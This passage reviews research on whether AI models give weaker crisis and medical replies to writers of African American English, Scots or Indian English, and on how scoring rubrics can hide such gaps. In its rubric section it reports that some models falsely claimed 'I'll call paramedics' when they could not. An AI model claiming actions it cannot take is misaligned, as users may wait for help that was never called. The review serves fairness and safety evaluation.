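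A current model can probably interpret all of these expressions, and words like "pills" would signal danger even if it misread the grammar. The risk is greater when a message has no such word, because the model would then have to both interpret an unfamiliar phrase and determine whether an ambiguous remark is about suicide. If it got either wrong, it might respond to a crisis as if the person were just having a bad day.

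People may also hint because they fear that speaking plainly will bring the police or involuntary hospitalization, and Black people may have particular reason to fear both. If such fears make speakers of a stigmatized dialect less direct, they could get weaker replies even from an assistant that understood their dialect perfectly. A matched-pair test would miss this problem because both versions of each message have the same content.

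### What happens when someone states an identity?

Most research on unequal responses to distress has looked at race or another aspect of identity. *Can AI Relate* (Gabriel et al., 2024) reported that GPT-4's responses to mental health posts were 2% to 15% less empathetic for Black posters than for a control group. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

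*CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a much more recent study, comes closest to testing dialect directly. The researchers made 16 versions of each of 654 suicidal posts from a Reddit support forum. Fifteen versions began with an added sentence such as "I'm Black" or "I'm an immigrant", and the other was left unchanged. Of the added sentences, nine stated a marginalized identity, four stated a majority identity such as white or straight, and two said that the writer was a student or teacher. The researchers gave every version to six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, and repeated the test with 500 posts from a second collection, on self-harm.

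Each model recognized the suicide risk about equally often for marginalized and majority identities. The same was true of naming a crisis resource, and the differences were less than two percentage points on both measures. The models differed far more from one another. Phi-4-mini recognized the risk in about half of its replies, while Gemini did so in at least 96%.

The explanation for the writer's distress did change. One writer was worried about rent after recent surgery. The reply mentioned "financial worries" when the post began with "I'm White," but when it began with "I'm an immigrant," the same part of the reply mentioned "your immigration status," which the writer had never described as a problem. Another writer was ashamed of their emotions, but the reply described them as ashamed of their bisexuality.

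The table shows how often the two most affected models blamed the writer's distress on their identity when the post gave no reason to.

| Model and posts | Marginalized identity | Majority identity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, suicidal posts | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, self-harm posts | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, suicidal posts | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, self-harm posts | 8.9% | 0.2% |

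Immigrants received these explanations most often. Gemini attributed their distress to being immigrants in 34% of its replies to the self-harm posts. Across all six models, such explanations were more common in replies to a separate set of posts about loneliness, which had no suicidal content, than in replies to the suicidal posts. The models may therefore rely more on identity when the message is less alarming.

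These replies sound sympathetic, but they could weaken empathy because the writer has to correct the assistant's account of their own life. The assistant's guess may sometimes be right, though. Goel and colleagues checked whether the post supported the explanation, not whether the explanation was true, and they didn't ask people how the replies made them feel.

The small differences in safety behavior are reassuring, but the evidence has limits. The main comparison averages nine marginalized identities, so a nine-point gap that affected only Black writers would appear as a one-point gap overall. Goel and colleagues also looked at individual identities and saw no clear pattern, which makes a large hidden gap less likely. They counted a crisis resource whenever certain names or phrases appeared in the reply, so their count doesn't measure how urgently the assistant recommended it. They suggest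 that safety training may have reduced the disparities found in earlier research. But they didn't score empathy overall, so we can't tell whether the gap Gabriel and colleagues reported has closed.

Two other studies use stated or assigned identities. *HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests, inserts 18 combinations of gender, ethnicity and age into social media posts to see whether a model's detection of suicide risk changes. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) simulates conversations with users of different ages and incomes. The four models it tested tended to respond worse to elderly users, but better to users with low or middle incomes than to those with high incomes. Each group had its own scenarios, so the conversations differed in more than age and income. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that lower-status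 users always get worse replies.

### Why "I'm Black" can't stand in for AAE

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that people often convey identity implicitly and that their study doesn't capture this. Adding "I'm Black" to a post gives the model information about the writer but doesn't change the description of the crisis. A post that originally said "I got my pills out last night" would keep those words in every version. AAE could change the words that describe the pills, the timing and the intent, so the model could misinterpret the danger.

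Explicit statements of identity and dialect can also affect a model differently, as they did in Hofmann and colleagues' experiments. Haq and Saldías suspect that explicit identity words trigger the behavior learned in safety training, while dialect does not. If so, a model might be careful to treat a self-described Black writer fairly but take no such care with someone who writes in AAE.

Writing in dialect might also avoid the problem that Goel and colleagues found, because a model may be less likely to explain someone's grief by their race if the word "Black" never appears. So we can't tell from their study whether the same problem would arise for AAE writers, or whether AAE writers would do better or worse than writers who state their race.

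### Do models misread emotion in AAE?

An assistant has to recognize distress before it can respond well, and the usual signs may not be equally informative for everyone. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai et al., 2024) found that these markers, including frequent use of words like "I" and "me," were about three times as predictive of depression for white Americans as for Black Americans. A screening program that relied on them would be less accurate for Black users. However, the study compared people by race, not dialect, and depressed people may express themselves differently even when they use the same grammar.

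Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, studied AAE itself. They selected 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half with many AAE features, and asked people to label the emotions in each. For the tweets with many AAE features, they used only the labels from African American annotators who spoke AAE. They then compared the labels with the output of several models.

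The models were more likely to label AAE tweets as angry when annotators had not. SpanEmo, a widely used emotion classifier, made this mistake in 25% of tweets with few or no AAE features and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o-mini made it in only about 12% of tweets on average, but 2.8 times as often in AAE. The models also missed sadness more often in AAE, by a factor of 3.1 for SpanEmo and 1.3 to 1.5 for the other leading models.

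Swearing may explain some of the false anger labels. Profanity influenced the labels given by the models and by annotators who didn't speak AAE more than it influenced those given by AAE-speaking annotators. The tweets also weren't matched pairs, so they could have differed in topic and tone as well as dialect.

The difference in annotators could also have affected the results. The AAE speakers tended to see more sadness than the other annotators, whatever the dialect of the tweet. Only AAE speakers labeled the tweets with many AAE features, so the models had more sadness to miss in those tweets. But the AAE speakers also tended to see more anger, which should have made a model less likely to be wrong when it detected anger there. The finding about false anger is therefore more convincing than the one about missed sadness.

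### From a misread emotion to a weaker reply

Suppose someone writes, "I'm so damn tired of this. Ain't nobody called to check on me. I'm done." Four things would have to happen for a misread emotion to weaken the reply:

1. The message contains features that models associate with anger, such as the swearing.
2. The model detects anger and overlooks despair.
3. It concludes that the writer is complaining about friends and is not in danger.
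4. It suggests ways to cool down or talk to the friends, without asking about suicide or naming a crisis line.

Dorn and colleagues provide evidence for the first two steps, though from tweets more than ten years old. Nobody has tested the third or fourth with crisis messages in AAE. A model might also make a different mistake at the third step by treating the anger as a threat to someone else and over-triaging the writer.

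The later steps may not follow. SpanEmo only labels emotions, whereas an assistant can answer a message without settling on a single emotion. It could detect the anger and still ask what "I'm done" means. Many suicidal people are angry, so anger is not a good reason to rule out suicide.

Recognizing a crisis also doesn't guarantee a good reply. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to suicidal disclosures, found that information about how a message had been classified did not reliably make replies safer. In some settings, it made them more attentive but less accurate. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models gave dangerous answers to some indirect messages that they could label as crises. How well a model understands AAE may therefore not reliably predict how well it responds to a crisis described in AAE.

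### Scots, Indian English and idioms of distress

People often describe suffering with phrases that are familiar in their culture but don't name an emotion or an illness. Clinicians call these idioms of distress. These idioms could be a particular problem for Indian English speakers, who may carry over phrases from another language, but the available evidence is about those other languages rather than Indian English.

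In *Lost without translation*, Shivaprakash, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) collected 247 phrases for four mood states, including depression and two forms of mania, from 11 languages spoken in India, mainly Bengali and Hindi. They used several models to convert each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and then had a program sort the embeddings into four groups. If a model had captured the moods, each group should have contained mostly one mood.

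IndicBERT, a model built for Indian languages, matched only 31% of the phrases to the right mood when they were in their original Indian scripts. Labeling every phrase as depression would have been right about 30% of the time. After bilingual psychiatrists translated the phrases into English, the best accuracy with a Google embedding model was 81%.

Shivaprakash and colleagues conclude that current models can't represent these moods directly from Indian languages, but that may be too strong a conclusion about assistants. With so many languages in the collection, the program may have grouped phrases by language instead of mood. When Gemini 2.5 Pro translated the phrases, accuracy was 80%, almost as high as with the psychiatrists' translations. Gemini must have understood most of the phrases to translate them that well, so an assistant built on it might also understand them in a conversation.

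The result is therefore only a loose guide to Indian English. A model would probably recognize the distress in a phrase such as "my mind is very troubled", which is already in English. Less obvious expressions could be harder to recognize, but no known study has tested them. The nearest evidence on tone is the low warmth ratings from Fleisig and colleagues' Indian participants, who rated a now very old model's responses to everyday messages.

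None of these studies of suicidal or emotional distress included Scots. We don't know whether an assistant would recognize despair in a message written fully in Scots, or whether it would respond differently if it did. We are less certain of this gap than of the one for AAE, because general searches may miss research on Scots, as they may miss research on Indian English.

Location could matter for both groups. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues ran their tests outside the United States, but the models still commonly gave American contact details. A US crisis line is little use to someone in Glasgow or Mumbai. Dialect might help here, because an assistant that recognized Scots or Indian English could offer a local number or ask where the writer lives. That number could be wrong, though, since many Scots and Indians live abroad.

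## Why might dialect change the response, and what remedies have been tried?

No study has shown that dialect weakens crisis replies, so any explanation for a gap is provisional. The possible causes are still worth separating because each needs a different remedy. For example, improving how an assistant interprets someone's English could prevent a mistake about when their pain began, but the assistant would still need their location to recommend a hotline in the right country.

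An assistant may respond differently to a dialect because it has learned negative associations with African American English (AAE), misreads the writer's emotions or the facts, or wrongly guesses the writer's location. Unbalanced training, poor search results and faulty speech recognition could also change the response. More than one of these causes could affect the same message, and some could make a reply more urgent instead of less.

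### Misreading the facts

A model may misunderstand what a writer's symptom is, when it started or how bad it is if it gives a dialect form its standard English meaning. It may then offer sensible advice for the wrong situation.

In AAE, "My chest be hurting when I climb the stairs" describes pain that keeps coming back with effort. That pattern suggests angina, which a doctor should assess soon but isn't always an emergency. "My chest hurting," without "be," usually means it hurts now. A model that confused the two could send the first writer to the hospital unnecessarily or, much worse, tell the second to book an appointment.

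The table gives more examples. The misreadings are hypothetical, except that researchers did find a model that failed to understand "he faded."

| Phrase | Usual meaning | Possible misreading | Effect on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "His chest been hurting," with "been" stressed (AAE) | The pain began long ago | It began recently | Too urgent; the reverse mistake is more dangerous |
| "He faded" (AAE) | He is high | He is tired or weak | Misses a possible overdose |
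| "Ma heid's awfy sair" (Scots) | My head is very sore | A vague complaint | Loses the severity |
| "I've had the boak aw day" (Scots) | I've felt like vomiting all day | Something disgusted me | Misses the nausea |
| "Chest pain since three days" (Indian English) | It began three days ago and continues | It happened three days ago | Treats current pain as past |
| "Loose motions" (Indian English) | Diarrhea | Unusual body movements | Misses possible dehydration |
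| "I am having tension" (Indian English) | I am stressed or worried | My muscles are tight | Misses emotional distress |

The meanings of "be" and "been" follow Fleisig and colleagues' guide, which draws on Lisa Green's 2002 description of AAE grammar. The Scots and Indian English meanings are common usage, but no known study has checked how models interpret these phrases in a medical message.

Models probably find some features of African American English (AAE) much easier than others. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) found that models seemed to interpret "ain't," double negatives and habitual "be" correctly. They had more trouble with forms that look like standard English but mean something slightly different, and "been" is one such form. Verb phrases were the most difficult. Unlike standard English, AAE uses "gone" for the future, as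 in "I'm gone do it later." In a suicidal message, that word would indicate that the person hasn't acted yet.

Those models are now old. In De Timmerman and colleagues' more recent test, all three model setups found every interview excerpt that contained habitual "be" or a double negative. Their mistakes were mostly false alarms. When GPT-4.1 mini reported that a speaker had dropped the "-s" from a verb, as in "he come," it was right less than a quarter of the time. But the models only had to say whether a feature was present, which is easier than using habitual "be," unprompted, to work out whether someone's chest hurts now. The test also left out stressed "been." *Analysis of LLM as a grammatical feature tagger for African American English* reports that unrelated features of a text can sway a model's judgment about habitual "be" and double negatives.

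Current models probably have less trouble with unfamiliar words than with familiar words that have a different meaning in the dialect. Dictionaries define "boak" and "loose motions", but a model could mistake a dialect's use of "been" for the standard one.

To check for misreading, researchers could ask the model to restate the symptom, its onset and its severity. They should do this in a separate conversation, since summarizing the facts first might improve the advice. If the model gets the onset wrong, it has misread the message, but if it gets the facts right and still gives weaker advice, something else is responsible. If misreading is the cause, adding "since this morning" to a message with an ambiguous "been" should also remove the difference in advice between dialects. Letting a model reason before it answers improved its detection of AAE grammar, but no known study has tested whether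 it also improves triage of messages in AAE.

### What models learn from training

A model has fewer chances to learn how people describe illness in AAE if its training text contains little AAE. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, examined 12 openly available collections of mostly English text. AAE appeared in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in every collection except one that keeps only educational material.

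Filtering makes the shortage worse. Developers often remove pages that contain words on a block list. In C4, a widely used collection, the list removed about 37% of the documents labeled as AAE but only about 8% of all documents. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and most were more likely to keep standard English than AAE.

Even the small percentages may be too high. When three AAE speakers checked a sample of the C4 documents that a program had labeled as AAE, they found AAE features in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Some of the real AAE was song lyrics, which don't show how someone would describe a stomachache to a doctor. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their full training text, so we can't tell whether it has the same shortage of AAE.

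A later stage of training could also contribute. Many developers use a reward model, a program that scores possible replies, to teach an assistant which answers people prefer. If the reward model can't distinguish good replies to AAE messages from bad ones, the assistant is trained less well to respond to AAE speakers.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 questions, each with a better and a worse reply. They then used rule-based programs to convert the questions and replies into AAE. Every reward model chose the better reply less often in AAE. Accuracy fell by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

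In one example, someone asked for help with blood test results. In standard English, a reward model gave the higher score to a reply that explained its limits and recommended a health professional. In AAE, it gave the higher score to a reply that enthusiastically offered to review the results. In another, someone asked where they could have a sick dog put down. The reward model scored a supportive answer higher in standard English but a refusal higher in AAE.

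These examples are less relevant to crises than they first appear. Each question had the same wording in both versions, so only the dialect of the replies differed. The four-point drop likewise reflects how reward models score AAE replies to AAE questions, but assistants usually answer AAE messages in standard English. Mire and colleagues didn't report how well reward models judge standard English replies to AAE messages, which would be the best evidence for this explanation.

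Using rules to convert text into AAE may also exaggerate the bias. All 17 reward models scored the converted replies lower than the standard versions. But on 2,365 pairs with human-written AAE, mostly tweets, six models favored standard English, nine favored AAE and two showed no clear preference. That test was limited because the models had to score each text without a question before it.

Researchers could test whether training on people's preferences causes the gap by comparing an open model's responses before and after that training. A gap that appeared only afterward would suggest that this training contributed to it. If the gap was already there, the original training text would be a more likely source.

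### Changing the model from the inside

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tests a remedy called activation steering, which changes a model's internal calculations while it is running. A model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers used it in four steps:

1. They gave each model 7,000 pairs of tweets in AAE and standard English, and recorded the activations for both versions.
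2. They subtracted the standard English activations from the AAE ones and averaged the differences. The result is a direction that roughly represents a shift from standard English to AAE.
3. They disrupted the model's processing of AAE features, then restored one layer at a time to find the four layers that most affected its preference between dialects.
4. They added a small amount of the AAE direction to those layers whenever the model ran.

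Before steering, when the six models had to choose between continuing an AAE tweet in AAE or in standard English, they chose AAE 30% to 44% of the time. Steering raised those rates by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 6 to 12 for fine-tuning, which retrains part of the model. Steering had little effect on continuations of standard English tweets, and scores on general knowledge and math tests changed by at most 2.5 points.

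Choosing an AAE continuation doesn't make a crisis reply better, so the study's second result is more relevant. The models labeled tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and before steering, they gave 15% to 53% of tweets a different label in AAE than in standard English. Some of that was general instability, since the two least consistent models also often changed their label between two AAE versions of the same tweet. Steering raised agreement between the dialects by 4 to 14 percentage points.

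A model that judges mood more consistently might also recognize distress more consistently, but the researchers didn't test crisis messages. Steering also requires access to a model's internals, which only the developers have for ChatGPT and Claude.

### Guessing where the writer lives

An assistant may infer the user's country from dialect and then apply what it has learned about that country's health system. Wong's headache case suggests how strong this effect can be. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave less urgent advice in Hindi than in English, even though it rated the case slightly more severe in Hindi (8.0 out of 10, compared with 7.7).

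Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the difference either. When the model translated the Japanese version into English before assessing it, the rate at which it recommended the emergency room rose from 0% to 37%. Changing the stated location also had large effects.

| Message | No location | United States | Mumbai | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% | 0% | 7% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% | Not tested | Not tested |
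| Japanese | 0% | 47% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% | Not tested | Not tested |

The English message with a Mumbai location is the closest example here to a message in Indian English. If a model infers India from "My father is having chest pain since morning," it might respond as though the writer had named Mumbai. Someone in New Jersey could then get weaker advice than a neighbor would.

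The advice could also be wrong in Mumbai. Wong argues that following local practice is appropriate when the model guesses the country correctly, since patients in some countries normally see a clinic doctor first. But the symptoms could come from rising pressure inside the skull, which is no less dangerous in India. The study has no judgments from doctors in any of the countries, so we can't tell which advice was right. Location should affect which number a person calls and how they reach care, but it is a weaker reason to change the advice on how soon to seek it.

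Recognizing a dialect can also help an assistant choose a local helpline, as long as the writer hasn't moved abroad. If an assistant can't tell whether an Indian English speaker is in India or Britain, it could give 112, which reaches emergency services in both countries.

A model will probably guess that AAE speakers are in the United States, which will usually be right. If inferred location explains the difference in responses, the effect should therefore be larger for Indian English and Scots than for AAE, and the gap should shrink when both versions of a message state the same location.

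Stating the patient's location might not remove the effect of language. When the stated location was the United States, the rate of urgent advice was 40% for English and 97% for Chinese, so the English message now got the less urgent advice. Perhaps mentioning the United States in a Chinese message makes the location seem more important. The study covers one model and one set of symptoms, so the percentages may not hold for chest pain or a suicidal crisis.

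### Finding the wrong information

Some assistants search a collection of documents before they answer. If dialect makes the search less accurate, the model may base its reply on less relevant documents even when it interprets the message correctly.

*Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, 2026) tested six search systems on health questions. For each question, the systems had to find the doctor's original answer among 112,165 answers from an online medical service. The researchers scored each search as 1/*r*, where *r* is the position of the correct answer in the results, so a correct answer in second place scores 0.5 and one in tenth place scores 0.1.

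Researchers compared 4,999 standard English questions with machine-made African American English (AAE) versions, and 647 real questions that a program had labeled as AAE with 659 real questions in standard English. They then had GPT-5-mini translate the 647 questions into standard English and searched again.

| Search system | Loss for machine-made AAE | Loss for real questions labeled AAE | Gain from translating the real questions |
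|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.051 | 0.091 | 0.044 |
| BGE-large | 0.050 | 0.034 (could be chance) | 0.032 |
| OpenAI te-3-large | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.000 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.027 | 0.062 | −0.004 |
| BM25 | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.077 | −0.005 |

A loss of 0.05 would result if the correct answer dropped from first place to second on 10 of every 100 questions. Every system did worse on AAE in both comparisons, but neither comparison isolates the effect of dialect well.

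The machine-made versions contain errors that no AAE speaker would make. One turned "I have a problem with my gum" into "She have a problem with for me gum," which changes the patient as well as the grammar. Among the real questions, the group labeled as AAE includes "bipolar type 2 can be cure?", which looks more like the English of a language learner. That group also asked more often about periods and babies, so the two groups differed in topic.

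The translation results help separate these explanations because each translated question keeps its original topic. Translation made almost no difference for three of the systems, including OpenAI's, so much of their loss on real questions probably came from the questions' content rather than their dialect. Translation helped BM25, which mainly matches words, and the two other systems. It could also help an assistant that relies on one of those, although the translating model could drop or change a symptom.

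Tang and colleagues didn't check whether the other documents near the top of the results were also useful, so a lower score doesn't always mean worse information. For the father with chest pain, a capable model shouldn't need to search before recommending an ambulance. Search matters more when the reply depends on a local service or an unusual poison. If search causes the gap, the gap should disappear when researchers turn search off or give the model the same documents for both versions of a message.

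### Speech recognition

People can also speak to an assistant. Some systems first convert speech to text, and any error at that stage reaches the model as if the person had typed it. Researchers usually measure these errors with the word error rate:

Word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, cite an earlier comparison of speech systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, which found error rates up to twice as high for African American speakers as for white speakers of standard English. If the rates were 10% and 20%, for example, a 20-word message would contain two errors for one group and four for the other. We can't estimate today's gap from systems that old.

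The number of errors matters less than which words they affect. "He ain't breathing" becomes a very different message if the system misses "ain't." One participant in the study by Mengesha and colleagues complained that a message "conveyed the opposite message than what I had originally intended." A transcript also leaves out breathlessness, slurred speech and crying. It removes the stress on "been" too, so speaking aloud doesn't necessarily solve the problem AAE speakers face in writing. An assistant that processes the sound directly could, in principle, use all these clues.

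Of the 30 African American participants in the diary study, 28 said they changed how they spoke so that voice technology would understand them, and 20 said that having to adjust bothered them. The researchers had chosen people who already believed that their speech caused errors, so the share who change their speech may be lower among all Black users. Someone whose father has collapsed may not have the time or presence of mind to switch dialects.

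Researchers could test whether speech recognition causes the gap by giving the assistant an accurate written transcript of the same recording. If the gap disappears, it must have come from the transcription. One participant, whose phone had called the wrong person, suggested that the system say the name aloud before dialing. An assistant could similarly repeat the key fact, such as "He isn't breathing, is that right?", while telling the person to call an ambulance.

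### Asking a clarifying question

An assistant could correct several of these mistakes by asking a short question. "Did the pain start today?" would clarify what "been" means, and "Where are you now?" would replace a guess about location. Wong recommends asking for the location when it is unknown but didn't test whether this improves the advice.

In an emergency, the assistant should give the main instruction before asking its question. It could tell the family to call an ambulance and then ask which country they are in. But if someone writes that they are "finna take these pills," asking whether they have swallowed any is part of the urgent response.

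Clarifying questions also have a drawback, because speakers of some dialects may have to answer more of them. People in crisis may stop replying if an assistant repeatedly fails to understand them. No known study has measured whether clarifying questions narrow a gap between dialects in how assistants respond to crises.

### Telling the model to ignore irrelevant details

If a model takes some people less seriously, an instruction to disregard irrelevant facts might help. Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, tried this with two epilepsy cases. In one, a patient had collapsed and shaken uncontrollably three times. The patient was either a male banker from Texas or an undocumented woman from Mexico with dirty clothes. The researchers asked six models for a diagnosis ten times per version, with and without an instruction to remove irrelevant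 facts before thinking about the case.

| Model | Correct without the instruction: banker / undocumented woman | Correct with the instruction: banker / undocumented woman |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% / 50% | 100% / 100% |
| Grok 4.1 | 60% / 0% | 10% / 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% / 30% | 100% / 0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 40% / 0% | 80% / 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% / 0% | 20% / 0% |

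The average gap between the two patients fell from 45 to 27 percentage points, and in the second case, about a change in medication, it fell from 25 to 8. Results varied widely by model. For diagnosis, the instruction eliminated the gap in Gemini and GPT-5.2 but widened it in Claude Sonnet, Kimi and Claude Opus. Grok's gap shrank mainly because Grok began to misdiagnose the banker too.

With only ten replies per version, some of these changes could be due to chance. The patients also differed in sex, nationality and wealth at the same time. Sex may be somewhat relevant, because seizures with a psychological cause are more common in women. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a remedy by its average effect. Xu and colleagues' instructions to keep medical content consistent also helped some assistants but not others.

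This remedy could work against stereotypes, but it fits dialect poorly. A model can ignore a patient's clothes without losing any medical information, but it needs the dialect in "I done took them pills" because the grammar shows when the person took them. A better instruction would tell the model to interpret the dialect's grammar carefully without judging the writer for using it. Bhansali and colleagues didn't vary dialect, and there is no known test of that wording.

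### Should the assistant reply in dialect?

Many Black Americans have reservations about language models replying in the writer's own dialect, though doing so might seem warmer. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, surveyed 104 Black Americans and asked 228 to assess African American English (AAE) written by language models. Participants wanted to choose when a model uses AAE, and tended to prefer standard English by default in formal settings. That preference may not apply to crisis conversations, which aren't exactly formal.

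Other research also suggests caution about having chatbots use AAE. De Timmerman and colleagues cite Basoah and colleagues, who found that African American users felt alienated both when AI writing tools failed to recognize AAE and when they tried to imitate it. They also cite Finch and colleagues, whose AAE-speaking participants rated chatbots less favorably the more AAE the chatbots used. According to Mire and colleagues, participants in that study trusted an AAE chatbot less than a standard English one. A loss of trust could be especially harmful when someone needs to be persuaded to call for help.

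Models also use AAE differently from its speakers. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' usage with that in recorded interviews and tweets, and found that models generally used features such as habitual "be" less often than people did in the same contexts. In De Timmerman and colleagues' test, between 5% and 7.5% of the models' turns contained at least one of five AAE features, compared with 14% of real speakers' turns.

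Activation steering may produce better imitations of dialect. In the study that tested it, three AAE speakers on the research team compared steered and ordinary continuations without knowing which was which. They flagged 5% of the steered versions as exaggerated and 35% of the ordinary ones. But they were judging tweets, and even a convincing imitation could feel presumptuous to someone who hadn't asked for it.

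De Timmerman and colleagues object to making AAE speakers request a reply in their dialect, because that burdens people whom these systems already serve less well. They would prefer models that adapt to the conversation without instructions. Adapting automatically conflicts with the wish for control that Sandoval and colleagues found, unless the assistant uses standard English until the person indicates otherwise.

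A reply in plain standard English can still show that the assistant understood, for example by suggesting what to say to a father who refuses to go to the hospital.

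## How can a scoring rubric create or hide a difference?

To find out whether dialect weakens replies, or whether a remedy helps, researchers have to score the replies against a rubric, the written criteria for a good response. The same replies can show a large dialect gap, a small one or none, depending on which criteria the rubric includes and who applies them.

### The same replies, scored three ways

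Suppose researchers write 100 pairs of messages about emergencies such as the father's chest pain. Both messages in a pair have the same clinical content, but one is in standard English and the other is in a dialect. An assistant answers all 200 messages, and the researchers count how many replies meet each of three criteria. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Criterion | Standard English | Dialect | Gap |
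|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions emergency help | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| Puts acting now first | 80 | 66 | 14 |
| Names a service the user can reach | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Average of the three | 83.3 | 78.0 | 5.3 |

Someone who used only the first criterion would conclude that dialect barely matters, and with only the third they would find no difference. The second criterion shows the gap that matters most clinically. Most of the weaker replies still mention emergency help, but only after something else, such as a list of possible causes. A frightened relative may act on the first thing they read and try an antacid before calling an ambulance.

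Averaging the criteria shrinks this 14-point gap to 5.3 points. Adding seven more criteria that both groups of replies met equally often would reduce the average gap to 1.6 points, even with the same replies.

Requiring a reply to meet all three criteria doesn't settle the matter either. Given these totals, between 50 and 70 of the standard English replies could meet all three, as could between 34 and 66 of the dialect replies. The gap could therefore be as large as 36 points against dialect or 16 points in its favor. Researchers can calculate the actual gap only if they keep a record of which criteria each reply met.

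The equal totals on the third criterion might also be misleading. Perhaps in 15 pairs only the standard English reply named a reachable service, and in 15 other pairs only the dialect reply did. Kondapally and colleagues use a measure that would detect this, called the counterfactual fairness gap:

Gap = average of |score for standard English − score for dialect| across all pairs

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the 30 mismatched pairs give a gap of 0.30, even though the average difference is zero. Researchers would need to subtract the variation between repeated answers to the same message, as in Gourabathina and colleagues' 2025 study.

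### When almost every reply passes

Lee (2026), in *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, tested eight models that played assistants in places such as a water park and a bar. Across 13,600 sessions about injuries and conflicts, almost all replies urged immediate medical attention. Lee therefore didn't code that advice, calling it "uninformative as a coded variable."

Referrals to crisis hotlines varied much more. When one person described violence by a partner, the models referred them to a hotline in 76% to 100% of sessions. When both partners were arguing in the chat and one had attacked the other with a blade, five models never referred them to a hotline, while Gemini did in 65% of sessions. This criterion therefore separates the replies better, but it doesn't necessarily identify the safest ones, because a hotline isn't the right response to every injury.

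An easy criterion is still worth keeping as a check for rare failures. In the invented example, the two dialect replies that never mention emergency help could be the most dangerous of all 200. Researchers should report such failures separately so that an average doesn't hide them.

The wording of the criterion also matters, because some of the models Lee tested claimed to be getting help themselves, with statements such as "I'll call paramedics." In one water park scenario with several people in the chat, seven of the eight models made such claims in at least 98% of sessions. A loose criterion such as "arranges emergency help" would credit these replies, but a user who believed one might wait for an ambulance that nobody had called. A safer criterion would count only steps that the user can take. Lee gave the models protective roles without saying what actions they could perform, so an ordinary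 assistant may claim to be getting help less often.

### Named help and urgent wording

Nepal and colleagues wrote a codebook that separates two things the word "referral" often combines. One code records whether the help is named, meaning the reply gives a specific service or number, or generic, such as advice to talk to someone. The other records how strongly the reply pushes the person to use it:

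- Urgent: "call 988 now"
- Recommending: "you should talk to a counsellor"
- Invitational: "you might consider" talking to someone

A reply that says 988 is available whenever the writer feels ready is specific but not urgent. If dialect changed the advice from "call now" to "you might consider calling," only the urgency score would show the difference.

The published results don't include the urgency code. Nepal and colleagues analyzed only codes that were relevant to their questions and on which their model judge, Grok 4.3, reached a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.60 with a human rater. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The code for named or generic help reached 0.86. Nepal and colleagues don't report a kappa for urgency, so researchers who want to use that code would need to test it first.

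They would also need to change two of its rules. The coder records the most urgent wording anywhere in the reply, so "call an ambulance now" counts the same in the opening line as after a paragraph about heartburn. That rule would erase the 14-point gap in the invented example. The coder also counts a service as named even if the user can't reach it, so a US hotline would earn full credit in a reply to someone in Glasgow.

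Chatbots that look identical on the first reply may differ later in the conversation. The average number of the simulated user's refusals before a chatbot stopped recommending help ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, out of a possible 10. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help after a refusal, only 2% asked what was stopping the person from getting it.

In the chest pain message, the father is already refusing to go to the hospital. A rubric could score whether the reply helps the family deal with his refusal. This would also test whether the assistant understood "He won't go to no hospital" without requiring it to comment on the grammar.

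### A rubric built from yes-or-no questions

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed test for suicidal conversations, developed mainly at the mental health company Spring Health. One model plays a person who may be suicidal, and another judges the chatbot's responses in five areas: noticing possible risk, asking about it, guiding the person to human care, being supportive, and respecting the limits of AI.

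The judge answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, starting with the most serious failures in each area. As soon as it finds a failure, it rates that area and moves on. The possible ratings are "best practice," "suboptimal but low potential for harm," "high potential for harm" and "not relevant." The result is a grid of 20 percentages, so a high score for supportiveness can't make up for a poor one for guiding people to care.

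However, stopping at the first failure could hide a dialect gap. Suppose neither reply in a pair gives a 24-hour crisis line, and the dialect reply also fails to tell someone in immediate danger to stay with another person. If the question about the crisis line comes first, the judge stops there and gives both replies the same rating, missing the second failure. Belli and colleagues note that the judge could answer every question instead. That would suit a dialect comparison better.

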